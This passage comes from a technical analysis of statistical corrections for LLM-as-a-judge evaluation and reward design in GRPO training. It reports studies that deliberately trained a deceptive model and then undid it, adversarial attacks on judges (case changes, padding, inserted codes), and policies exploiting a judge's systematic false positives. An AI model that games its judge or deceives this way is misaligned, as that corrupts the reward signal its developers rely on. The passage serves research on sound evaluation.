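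The denominator is Youden's J, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the other quantities. In this example, suppose people label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to estimate the judge's error rates, and the judge then scores an unlimited number of new answers. The 95% interval is still about 57% ± 6.8 points. Labeling 200 randomly chosen answers and ignoring the judge would give ± 6.9 points, so using the judge adds almost no precision.

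Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and just above that level the judge helps only if about half of the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier.

### Prediction-powered inference

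Prediction-powered inference also works for scores on a scale. It combines a small random sample that has both human and judge scores with a larger sample that has only judge scores:

estimate = mean human score + λ × (mean judge score on unlabeled answers − mean judge score on labeled answers)

If people label a random sample, the expected value of the bracket is zero however biased the judge is, so the bracket adds no bias for any fixed λ. A well-chosen λ makes the estimate more precise by adjusting for a labeled sample that happens to be unusually good or bad.

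The same formula works for paired differences. In the headings example, suppose the judge gives B a lead of 0.20 on 1,600 unlabeled prompts and 0.17 on another 100 prompts, where people score B 0.02 lower. With λ = 1, the corrected lead is −0.02 + (0.20 − 0.17), or 0.01.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that, in large samples, using λ = 1 is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For pass/fail verdicts, the best choice of λ gives the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve. Analysts usually estimate this λ from the labeled data, in a version of the method called PPI++.

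The gain depends on how well the judge predicts human scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of human labels a judge saves is about the squared correlation between human and judge score differences, when unlabeled answers greatly outnumber labeled ones. Even a judge that tends to rank answers backward can save labels, since squaring removes the sign. Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4. At that level, human labels on 30 of 300 judge-scored answers are about as informative as 47 human labels without the judge. Below 0.2, the judge is not worth using.

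Prediction-powered inference needs labeled answers from the same mix as the unlabeled ones, which is a problem when a policy improves during training. Suppose people label answers from an early checkpoint, when 30% are correct. The judge from the Rogan–Gladen example would accept 41% of them, an excess of 11 points. At a later checkpoint the judge accepts 60%, so prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 and the old labels subtracts 11 points and gives 49%, when the true figure is 57.1%. Lee and colleagues point out that Rogan–Gladen stays correct here as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

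### Mapping judge scores to labels

Landesberg (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, uses isotonic regression to convert each judge score to an estimate of the label it stands for. This method fits the curve with the smallest squared error from the labels, among curves that never decrease as the judge score rises.

Suppose equal numbers of labeled answers have judge scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and their average labels are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7. The average label drops from score 5 to score 6 and again from 7 to 8, so the method averages each of those pairs. The fitted values are 0.3, 0.45, 0.45, 0.75 and 0.75, and their mean is still 0.54. The developer can then convert the judge scores of unlabeled answers to these fitted values and average them. If the judge also favors longer answers, a fallback version combines the judge score with response length and fits the curve to the result.

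An isotonic curve cannot improve a judge's ranking of answers to one prompt, because it either keeps the order or creates ties. It also converts equal judge scores to the same value, even if one policy's style earned it extra points. Landesberg therefore labels a few answers from each policy and tests whether the labels equal the converted scores on average. On a benchmark of 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, a curve fitted to one policy's answers passed this test for three others. The curve failed for a deliberately unhelpful policy, whose labels averaged 0.31 below the converted scores.

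### How often the intervals contain the truth

A confidence interval's coverage is the share of repeated studies in which it contains the true value. A good 95% interval has 95% coverage. The table compares coverage with and without corrections.

| Study | Data | Target | Raw judge scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landesberg | Average quality of chatbot policies | 95% | 0% | About 95% |
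| Lee and colleagues | Simulated accuracy, sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | 95% | Near 0% for most true accuracies | Close to 95% |
| Lee and colleagues | Win rates of six chatbots | 95% | Not reported | 95% to 99% |
| Chen and colleagues | Win rates for three pairs of chatbots | 90% | 0% to nearly 100% | PPI++ near 90%, Rogan–Gladen 100% |
| Gao and colleagues | Differences between translation systems | 95% | About 30% | Close to 95% |

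Landesberg's finding of zero coverage is weaker evidence against raw judge scores than it looks. The scores were not on the same scale as the labels, and an offset shared by every policy would make the intervals miss the true values without affecting comparisons between policies. The labels also came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can predict an expensive one, but it doesn't show that the judge can predict human judgments.

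An interval can have good coverage and still be too wide to be useful. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, when a win rate can only lie between 0 and 1. PPI++ intervals were much narrower, at 0.27 to 0.30. But people had labeled 10% of the comparisons, or 41 to 49 per pair of chatbots, and a standard interval from those labels alone would be even narrower, at about 0.23 to 0.26. The judges apparently added no precision, which is unsurprising because their J was between 0.14 and 0.46. Gao and colleagues got better results with translation, where the corrected intervals were consistently narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

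### Where the corrections fail

With few labels, the estimate of λ is unstable, and intervals computed without accounting for this are too narrow. Arawjo's software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels and recommends at least 30 per group. A judge can also look perfect on a small sample. If it matches all 30 human labels, the correction has no errors to correct, yet the judge's true error rate could be as high as 9.5%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented labels per group, one where the judge's score is slightly too high and one where it is slightly too low.

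The labeled answers must also be a random sample. When Arawjo simulated people labeling a nonrandom selection of answers, one corrected test rejected 59% of true null hypotheses in the worst case. Adjusting the judge's instructions to fit the labeled answers causes a similar problem, because the judge then makes fewer errors on those answers than on others.

Comparisons between models are especially unreliable if the judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the answer. Suppose models A and B are each right half the time and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. The judge then accepts 55% of A's answers and 65% of B's. A developer who applies A's error rates to both models estimates accuracies of 50% for A and (0.65 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 64% for B. The correction increases B's false lead from 10 points to 14.

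*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger error of this kind on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The table shows the judge's estimates of Gemma's lead.

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
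|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made a wrong conclusion much worse, and estimating them separately gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval excludes the true value, which an unlucky labeled sample could explain. As J approaches zero, the best λ does too, so PPI++ relies increasingly on the human labels, while Rogan–Gladen divides by a number close to zero.

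Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before sharing error rates, but warns that passing the check is not enough. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Sharing the error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval of −15.6 to −3.0.

A similar check is a permutation test that shuffles the model names among the answers that people marked as wrong and compares how often the judge accepts each model's answers. Small samples limit this test too. If the judge accepts 6 of 15 wrong answers from one model and 12 of 15 from the other, the false-positive rates are 40% and 80%, but the two-sided p-value is 0.06, so the test does not reject equal rates at the 5% level.

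### Adding human labels to a permutation test

Gao and colleagues combine a sign-flip test with prediction-powered inference to compare two systems on the same inputs. They use human labels to correct for the judge's bias, and sign flips to account for chance when there are too few labels to rely on a normal approximation.

Each labeled input has a human score difference and a judge score difference. The test assumes that these are jointly symmetric around their averages. If the systems are equally good, the average human difference is zero, but the average judge difference need not be. One way to carry out the test is as follows:

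1. Compute the prediction-powered estimate of the difference in quality.
2. Subtract the average judge difference from every judge difference. This removes the judge's overall preference for one system and leaves the estimate unchanged.
3. Flip signs at random. On a labeled input, the human difference and the centered judge difference flip together. On an unlabeled input, only the centered judge difference flips.
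4. Recompute the estimate, repeat many times, and compare the original estimate with the results.

A sign-flip test on raw judge scores omits the centering, so it treats the judge's bias as evidence. In the headings example, the 1,600 unlabeled prompts alone give a p-value of about 0.00006. If the human differences also have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.7 with the judge differences, the corrected lead of 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.16 and a p-value of about 0.95.

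Gao and colleagues tried the combined test on six translation datasets, with 20 to 200 labeled inputs, 800 unlabeled ones and 1,000 random sign flips per test. It detected real differences more often than a sign-flip test on the human labels alone. A prediction-powered test that assumes a normal distribution had even more power, especially with few labels. But in simulations with heavy-tailed scores and few labels, that test rejected too many true null hypotheses, and Gao and colleagues recommend the combined sign-flip test as more reliable in small samples.

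Arawjo uses sign flips for a narrower purpose, in a corrected version of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test randomly flips the signs of the labeled human differences 200 times to estimate how much the human part of the statistic varies by chance. It then computes the p-value from a standard t distribution.

The drawback of the combined test is that it assumes the judge's score differences are symmetric, as well as the human ones. A judge that gives most of one system's answers a small bonus and a few of them a large penalty would violate this assumption, even if the human score differences were symmetric.

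## Can a comparison with shuffled pairs be the reward?

A developer could also define the reward as the amount by which a response's score exceeds the scores of shuffled pairs. Under GRPO, this has no effect if all the rollouts in a group share one null distribution, but it can change their ranking if each has its own.

### Why a shared null cancels

Suppose the judge scores one prompt together with many responses to other prompts, and these null scores have mean m and standard deviation s. The developer then replaces each reward rᵢ with a calibrated one:

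zᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

This shifts and rescales every score in the group equally, which, as noted earlier, leaves the advantages unchanged. If r̄ is the mean of the original rewards and σ their standard deviation, m and s drop out:

[(rᵢ − m)/s − (r̄ − m)/s] / (σ/s) = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

The policy therefore gets the same update however many shuffles went into estimating m and s.

The GRPO advantage already compares each score with a shuffled distribution. If we randomly assign the six scores 9, 8, 7, 6, 4 and 2 to the six rollouts, the score that any one rollout receives has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.38. GRPO subtracts this mean from each rollout's actual score and divides the result by this standard deviation.

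Some versions of GRPO subtract the group mean but do not divide by the group's standard deviation. The calibrated advantage is then (rᵢ − r̄)/s, so m still cancels but s does not. A one-point gap counts for 2 on a prompt where s is 0.5, and for 0.5 on a prompt where s is 2. Dividing by s therefore changes the weight of each prompt but not the order of its rollouts. The spread of the judge's scores for off-topic responses, which s measures, may have little to do with the judge's noise on relevant ones, so this weighting may not have the useful effect of giving less weight to prompts where the judge is noisy.

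### A null for each response

The alternative is to keep the response fixed and change the prompt. The judge scores each rollout with its own prompt and with several others, and the reward is the first score minus the average of the rest. Here is an example with four rollouts:

| Rollout | Score with own prompt | Average with other prompts | Difference | Advantage from raw score | Advantage from difference |
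|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1.00 | −0.23 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.61 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1.67 | −1.15 |

Rollout A has the highest raw score, but it also scores 6 on prompts it does not answer. After the subtraction, A gets a negative advantage and B becomes the best rollout.

To see what the subtraction removes, split the judge's score into parts:

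score = overall mean + a(x) + b(y) + f(x, y)

Here a(x) is the judge's leniency on prompt x, b(y) is the score response y gets under any prompt, and f(x, y) is the additional score for how well y fits x, which averages zero over prompts. The average score of y over other prompts estimates b(y) plus a constant. Subtracting that average removes b(y), and subtracting the group mean then removes a(x), so the policy trains only on f(x, y).

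*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures five style biases of reward models. Four of them concern features of the response alone, namely length, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. If the judge rewards these features equally under every prompt, their effects belong to b(y) and the comparison with shuffled pairs removes them. The fifth bias favors responses that reuse words from the prompt. It belongs to f(x, y), so the comparison doesn't remove it, and it makes up a larger share of what is left.

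The subtraction also does not remove the judge's false positives on relevant answers. A confident wrong solution to an algebra problem scores well when paired with that problem and badly when paired with others, just as a correct solution does.

Worse, subtracting b(y) removes credit for real quality. Clear writing, honesty and politeness are good under any prompt, so the judge's credit for them is part of b(y). Suppose one response is accurate and scores 7 with its own prompt and 4 with others, while a second contains a dangerous falsehood and scores 5 and 2. Both differences are 3, so the second response gets the same reward despite the falsehood.

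The method can also fail when scores hit a floor. If the judge gives every off-topic response 1 out of 10, all the nulls equal 1, and subtracting them lowers every score equally. Any bias toward long responses among the relevant ones then goes uncorrected. Prompts close to the original work better because the judge can still score some mismatched responses higher than others.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how large these parts are for trained reward models. Whether a response was paired with its own prompt had by far the largest influence on its score, 4 to 18 times the effect of which response it was. Fit need not dominate within a GRPO group, though, because all the rollouts are paired with their own prompt and share most of this advantage. They also found that replacing one wrong prompt with another moved a response's score about as much as changing the response. A null from one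 random prompt per rollout would therefore add about as much noise as the bias it removes. Using the same set of other prompts for every rollout in the group cancels the part of this noise that comes from prompts that tend to raise or lower scores for all responses.

A correction that takes less compute is to estimate the bias from scores the developer already has, as *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) does for length. The developer has to name the bias in advance, whereas re-pairing removes generic preferences that nobody has thought of. But re-pairing can also remove credit for honesty and clear writing, which a length correction mostly leaves alone.

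Some evidence suggests that changing a response's style does not usually improve its measured fit to the prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trained a decoder on 20,000 prompts to recover the prompt from the response. By this measure, the response that people preferred scored higher than a stylistic rewrite of itself in roughly 80% of cases. However, GPT-4o-mini produced the rewrites and may have removed some detail as well as changing the style. No published experiment appears to have trained a policy on judge scores minus a null for each response.

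### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Economists met a similar problem when they tried to pay people for honest reports that nobody could check. If they paid two people for agreeing about an item, both could earn the maximum by always giving the same answer, without looking at the item.

Multi-task peer prediction removes this incentive with shuffled pairs. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe a 2013 mechanism by Dasgupta and Ghosh that works as follows:

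1. Two people report on several items, at least one of which they share.
2. Each earns 1 if they agree on the shared item.
3. Each loses 1 if the first person's report on a second item matches the other's report on a third.

Neither person knows which items serve which purpose. Two people who always answer "good" gain 1 and lose 1, for a total of zero.

The average payment depends on how much more often two reports occur together than they would by chance:

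Δᵢⱼ = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)

P(i, j) is the probability that the first person reports i and the second reports j about the same item. P(i)P(j) is the corresponding probability for different items. In an example from the paper, both people say "yes" about 40% of items, both say "no" about 30%, and they disagree about the rest, so they agree on 70% of shared items. Each says "yes" 55% of the time, so their reports on different items would match 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. The reward is the gap between these two rates, so honest reports receive 0.195 on average. A permutation test would compare the same two rates, but it would test whether the gap could be due to chance.

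The rule can reward misreporting on graded scales. If one person gives an essay 1 out of 5, the other is more likely than usual to give it a 2. Both can then earn more by reporting 1 whenever they see a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 peer assessments from online courses and found that the condition that rules out merging grades this way held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none with more than three.

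Their solution, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, counts two reports as agreeing if Δᵢⱼ is positive. A 1 and a 2 then count as a match, so merging them gains nothing. No strategy earns more than honest reporting, and reports that ignore the item earn strictly less. The designer only needs to know which pairs of grades are positively correlated. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) adds that honesty is strictly the best reply to an honest partner if no two grades have the same pattern of positive correlations. A five-point scale on which only equal and neighboring grades are positively correlated meets this condition.

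Under GRPO, the original payment rule would no longer stop the policy from learning to agree with its peer by default. The rule's penalty comes from the policy's answers to other prompts, so it is the same for every rollout in the current group and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The developer can avoid this by basing the penalty on a comparison between the rollout being scored and the peer's answers to other prompts.

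For example, suppose the policy has to say whether a proof is valid. A peer model says "valid" 80% of the time in general, but only 60% of the time for this proof. Rewarding plain agreement gives "valid" an average reward of 0.6 and "invalid" 0.4. Subtracting the rollout's average agreement with verdicts on other proofs, which is 0.8 for "valid" and 0.2 for "invalid", changes these rewards to −0.2 and 0.2. The policy then learns to favor "invalid" here because the peer says "valid" less often than usual.

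### A judge that spots shuffled pairs

Free text rarely matches word for word, so counting agreements does not work for most LLM responses. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, have a judge decide whether two responses come from the same source, such as the same article. They use its verdicts to estimate the total variation distance mutual information (TVD-MI):

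TVD-MI = ½ Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|

The sum runs over all pairs of responses x and y. TVD-MI is 0 if the two responses are unrelated and approaches 1 if they always reveal a shared source. In the example with yes and no reports, each of the four terms is 0.0975, so TVD-MI is 0.195, the same as the reward for honesty.

Suppose the judge says "same source" for a share TPR of real pairs and a share FPR of shuffled ones. Then TPR − FPR is Youden's J for this task. It cannot exceed TVD-MI, because the judge in effect picks a set of pairs to accept, and TVD-MI is the largest difference any such set can have between its probability among real pairs and its probability among shuffled ones. A perfect judge would accept exactly the pairs more likely to be real than shuffled, and its J would equal TVD-MI. Robertson shows that, within a broad family of information measures, total variation is essentially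 the only one whose best judge answers just yes or no. Total variation is therefore convenient for models that return text without probabilities.

The data-processing inequality protects the score against manipulation. If an agent alters its response using only the response itself and random noise, the result cannot contain more information about another agent's response than the original did, so this scoring rule gives the agent no reason to distort what it knows in this way. In the yes-or-no example, randomly flipping 20% of one person's reports multiplies every Δᵢⱼ by 0.6, so TVD-MI falls from 0.195 to 0.117.

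The inequality holds for the true TVD-MI but can fail for the judge's estimate of it. When Robertson and Koyejo changed the case of letters at regular intervals, the estimate rose by 0.07, although the change could not have added information.

### How well it works

Robertson and Koyejo gave GPT-4o-mini about 30 different instructions for each of ten translation, summarization and peer-review datasets. Some instructions asked for faithful work, and others asked for a change of style, a deliberate distortion or minimal effort. The main test was whether a pair of faithful responses scored higher than a pair with one faithful response and one distorted or minimal-effort response. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores separate the two kinds of pair no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means they separate them perfectly.

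TVD-MI had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77 on the nine translation and summarization datasets and 0.54 on peer reviews. When the same model was used as an ordinary quality judge with access to the source text, its AUC was 0.65 to 0.74 on the translation and summarization datasets and 0.48 on peer reviews. The quality judge did better than TVD-MI on only one dataset.

They then attacked the method on one dataset of Reddit posts, by changing letter case, adding tags, padding the text or inserting short codes.

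| Attack | TVD-MI | Quality judge with source | Quality judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.66 | Not reported |
| Letter case | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Tags | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Padding | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Inserted codes | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Robertson and Koyejo summarize the AUC under attack as 0.70 to 0.77. TVD-MI was clearly the best of the three under every attack, but it was also better before the attacks. Two of the attacks hardly affected the judge that could see the source, and none of the attackers adapted to the scoring rule.

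High TVD-MI does not mean high quality. Among the peer reviews, those that misrepresented a paper's results had an average score of 0.893, almost the same as the 0.901 for faithful reviews. Reviews by human experts scored only 0.818, probably because they had less in common with the other reviews, which all came from GPT-4o-mini.

The method fails most clearly when responses share useless content. The data-processing inequality does not cover an agent that goes back to the source and adds as many specific details as possible. In the extreme case, if every response began by repeating the prompt, the judge would identify every real pair, and J would reach 1 even if all the answers were wrong. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge this weakness but did not test it.

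One possible remedy is to measure only information beyond the prompt. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) similarly measures what two peer reviews share beyond superficial information such as the paper's abstract. It uses pointwise mutual information, the amount by which one response raises the log-probability of another. If this were calculated with the prompt already given, a response would earn nothing for repeating the prompt, but it would still earn reward for details from the source that don't help to answer the question.

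### Training on peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train a model. They first made Llama-3.1-8B deceptive by training it on 50,000 misleading answers. To undo this, they had four copies of Llama answer questions from a pool of about 37,000, with one copy under instructions to deceive. A tiny "expert" model with 135 million parameters scored each answer by how much it helped to predict the others:

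score of answer s = Σ [log P(answer t | answer s) − log P(answer t)]

The sum runs over the target answers t. The deceptive model then trained on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The training recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers, and it worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters.

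The result is impressive for such a small expert, but it isn't evidence for a shuffled null. When several answers to one question share the same targets, they also share the baseline log P(answer t), so it cancels from the ranking, just as a shared null cancels from GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the method is robust to optimization pressure. Their experiment tests this only weakly because they scored all the answers before training, so the policy could not find new answers that exploited the expert.

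The scores also correlate only weakly with whether individual answers are correct. In a separate test, the correlation was 0.10 for the 135-million-parameter expert, 0.19 for the best expert and −0.16 for the largest. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label, but that cannot fully explain them, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would have a correlation of 0.80. When averaged over whole subjects, the scores tracked accuracy better in science and mathematics (0.66) than elsewhere (0.33), and in general knowledge the correlation was −0.56.

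Agreement among a policy's own rollouts is especially risky as a reward. All the rollouts in a GRPO group come from one policy, so a mistake the policy usually makes will also be the majority answer. With one 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. Results were better with a much smaller expert.

In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) jointly trained three models, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models answer a question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. The score r of an earlier answer is how much it raises the log-probability of the reference. Average accuracy rose by 3.0, 2.2 and 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems.

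These gains are hard to credit to the score. Each of the earlier models trains on its own answer with weight 1/(1 + e^(r/3)), so an answer with r = 0 has a weight of 0.5 and one with r = 6 has 0.12. Training a model on its own answer makes that answer more likely, so the formula reinforces the least informative answers most, although Feng and colleagues describe it as correcting the less informative answers more strongly. The gains may come instead from the last model in each round, which trains on the reference answer.

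### Ranks and p-values as rewards

A developer might prefer to use a rank or a p-value as the reward, because neither depends on the judge's scale. Ranking eight rollouts within their group gives p-values of 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1, so even the best rollout cannot reach 0.05. Unless there are ties, every group contains the same eight values, so the advantages are always 1.53, 1.09, 0.65, 0.22 and their negatives. Ranks limit the effect of a single extreme score, but they don't reduce noise.

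Conformal p-values, which compare each score with a fixed set of wrong responses, can be much finer-grained. But if all rollouts use the same reference set, a higher score always means an equal or lower p-value. A reward based on these p-values can change the spacing between rollouts or create ties, but it cannot correct their order.

A p-value from re-pairing can change the order of the responses because each has its own null, but it saturates. Suppose the judge scores each rollout under seven other prompts. Most of the relevant responses will score higher under their own prompt than under any of the seven, so they will all have a p-value of 1/8 and GRPO won't be able to distinguish them. The difference between the matched and mismatched scores is a better reward, since it still separates small margins from large ones.

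Ranks within the group cause another difficulty, because one rollout's reward then depends on the others. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what GRPO does with such rewards, mainly for the version without division by the standard deviation. Normally, subtracting the group mean reduces noise without changing the average update, because a response has no influence on the rewards of the others. If it does have an influence, the mean contains part of its own effect. For a group of K rollouts, the average update favors responses with a high value of

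own reward − (effect on the other rollouts' total reward) / (K − 1)

GRPO favors responses that lower the rewards of the others in the group. To raise the group's average reward, it would have to add in each response's full effect on the others' rewards.

If a rollout's reward is its rank within its group, the group's average reward is constant, so training cannot raise it. GRPO still pushes the policy toward responses that beat the others, but this push is generally not the gradient of any function of the policy. If it were, making response B more common would change the push toward A by the same amount as making A more common changes the push toward B. When A beats B, these changes have opposite signs.

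This matters less than it may seem when the judge gives each response a single score, because the responses then have a consistent order and the policy can move toward the highest-scoring ones. Gao and colleagues consider win rates within a group harmless when they are the only reward. But when the judge compares pairs, response A might beat B, B might beat C, and C might beat A, and the policy could then cycle among the three.

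Rewarding rollouts for agreeing with each other has a different defect. In a group of two, both rollouts get the same agreement reward, so it gives neither an advantage. In a group of eight, GRPO gives the agreement term only 3/7 of its proper weight relative to the rest of the reward. Comparing each rollout with responses from a separate, fixed model avoids this problem, and so does using a response null with a fixed set of other prompts.

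Gao and colleagues confirmed their predictions on a 9-billion-parameter model, using rewards for variety rather than agreement. In one experiment, the model had to reproduce the spread of public opinion on survey questions. With two rollouts per question, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, because the model nearly always gave the majority answer. Their corrected version, which credits each rollout with the change it makes to the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08. With eight rollouts, the error was 0.18 for GRPO and 0.08 for the corrected version, so larger groups did not remove the gap. Dividing by the standard deviation did not help either.

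### Dropping uncertain rollouts

A developer can also leave the scores unchanged and exclude rollouts whose scores seem unreliable. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RaRE. Two judges rate each rollout against a rubric. If their ratings are too far apart, the method replaces the rollout's reward with the average of the remaining rewards, so its advantage is zero.

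This gate also changes the advantages of the other rollouts. Suppose four rollouts score 8, 7, 7 and 4, and the gate excludes the last one. Its reward becomes the average of the other three, 7.33, and the advantage of each rollout that scored 7 falls from 0.33 to −0.82.

RaRE also weights the judges by confidence. Each judge gives a probability for every rating from 1 to 5. RaRE averages the ratings, weighted by these probabilities, and gives the judge less weight if the probabilities are spread out.

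The policy was a 4-billion-parameter model trained with eight rollouts per prompt. The table shows the results on HealthBench for the judges DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone (best of five single judges) | 0.339 |
| Both, with confidence weights | 0.330 |
| Both, with the gate but ordinary ratings | 0.295 |
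| Both, with confidence weights and the gate | 0.364 |

The combination clearly beat the best single judge in this comparison, while each part alone did worse than both judges. With a different pair of judges, adding the gate to a plain average raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347. On GPQA-Diamond, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not significant over five training runs.

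The effect of the threshold makes the HealthBench result less convincing. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the second pair of judges gave these scores:

| Share of rollouts dropped | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 |
| 2% | 0.273 |
| 5% | 0.330 |
| 9% | 0.301 |
| 14% | 0.251 |

Dropping 2% of rollouts hurt while dropping 5% helped, for no obvious reason. Differences between training runs are a likely explanation, and the reported confidence intervals, which only cover the choice of test prompts, don't account for these differences. Liu and colleagues also chose the threshold using prompts from the final HealthBench test, and this overlap favors RaRE. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the grader, but RaRE still came first when a model from another family regraded the responses.

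A gate based on disagreement cannot detect errors that the judges share, and Kohli found such errors to be common. Liu and colleagues point out that the gate can also exclude a rollout when one judge has correctly spotted a safety problem that the other missed.

RaRE uses a fixed threshold and no null distribution, but a permutation test could supply one. The developer would score every rollout several times and use the earlier test to check whether the group's scores vary by more than the judge's noise. If the test is not significant, all the advantages in the group become zero. Unlike subtracting a shared null, this changes GRPO's update, because it stops GRPO from magnifying gaps that may be noise. It would also discard real differences too small to detect with a few calls per rollout. At the 5% level, one in 20 groups with no real differences would still pass, with advantages as large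 as those of any other group.

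## Does false-positive control survive training?

Developers usually calibrate a judge on answers from the policy they are about to train. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common. If the judge's errors are random, its false-positive rate stays at the measured level, and learning mostly just slows down. If the errors depend on something the policy can learn to produce, the rate can rise from a few percent to nearly 100%.

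### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a judge accepts correct answers at a rate TPR and wrong answers at a rate FPR, and nothing else about an answer affects the verdict. Let r* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

average reward = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r*

GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant FPR. What remains is the true reward multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is Youden's J. Dividing by the group's standard deviation adds a second factor. In a large group, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

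J / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of answers that the judge accepts.

For example, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.4 has a J of 0.5. The gap is 1.05 on a prompt the policy gets right half the time, compared with 2 for a perfect judge. It is 1.01 on a prompt the policy gets right only 5% of the time, compared with 4.59 for a perfect judge. The judge loses about half of the signal on the first prompt and more than three-quarters on the second.

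Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to model how the share p of wrong answers changes during training:

change in p = −η × J/√(q(1 − q)) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so accuracy rises if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and falls if J is negative. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J changes how fast the model learns but not the accuracy it finally reaches. They estimate that a J of 0.5 doubles the number of training steps needed, which is exact only for the version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The delay also grows late in training, because the remaining error after t steps shrinks like 1/t² with a perfect judge but only like 1/t with a judge that rejects some correct answers.

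To test the model, they trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on Python problems and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi (2026) add in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, that accuracy also differed with the type of error, which J does not capture. At J = 0.3, the policy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without noise.

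Flipping a share f of all verdicts gives J = 1 − 2f, so learning should stop when f reaches 50%. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips, and it learned nothing at 50%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4. In another study, flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Tolerance to noise depends on the policy and the training setup as well as on J.

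Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if training includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy settles at a lower accuracy because the errors shrink the reward signal but not the penalty. The size of the drop depends on the penalty's weight, β. In the simplest version, without division by the standard deviation, training can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most e^(J/β). With β = 0.5, a policy that starts at 20% accuracy ends at 65% with a perfect judge (J = 1) and 40% with a J of 0.5. With β = 0.04, it ends above 99.9% in both cases.

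### False positives that the policy can learn

The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct, while the chance of a systematic error also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. If the judge accepts wrong answers that have this property, the policy can exploit these false positives by making the property more common.

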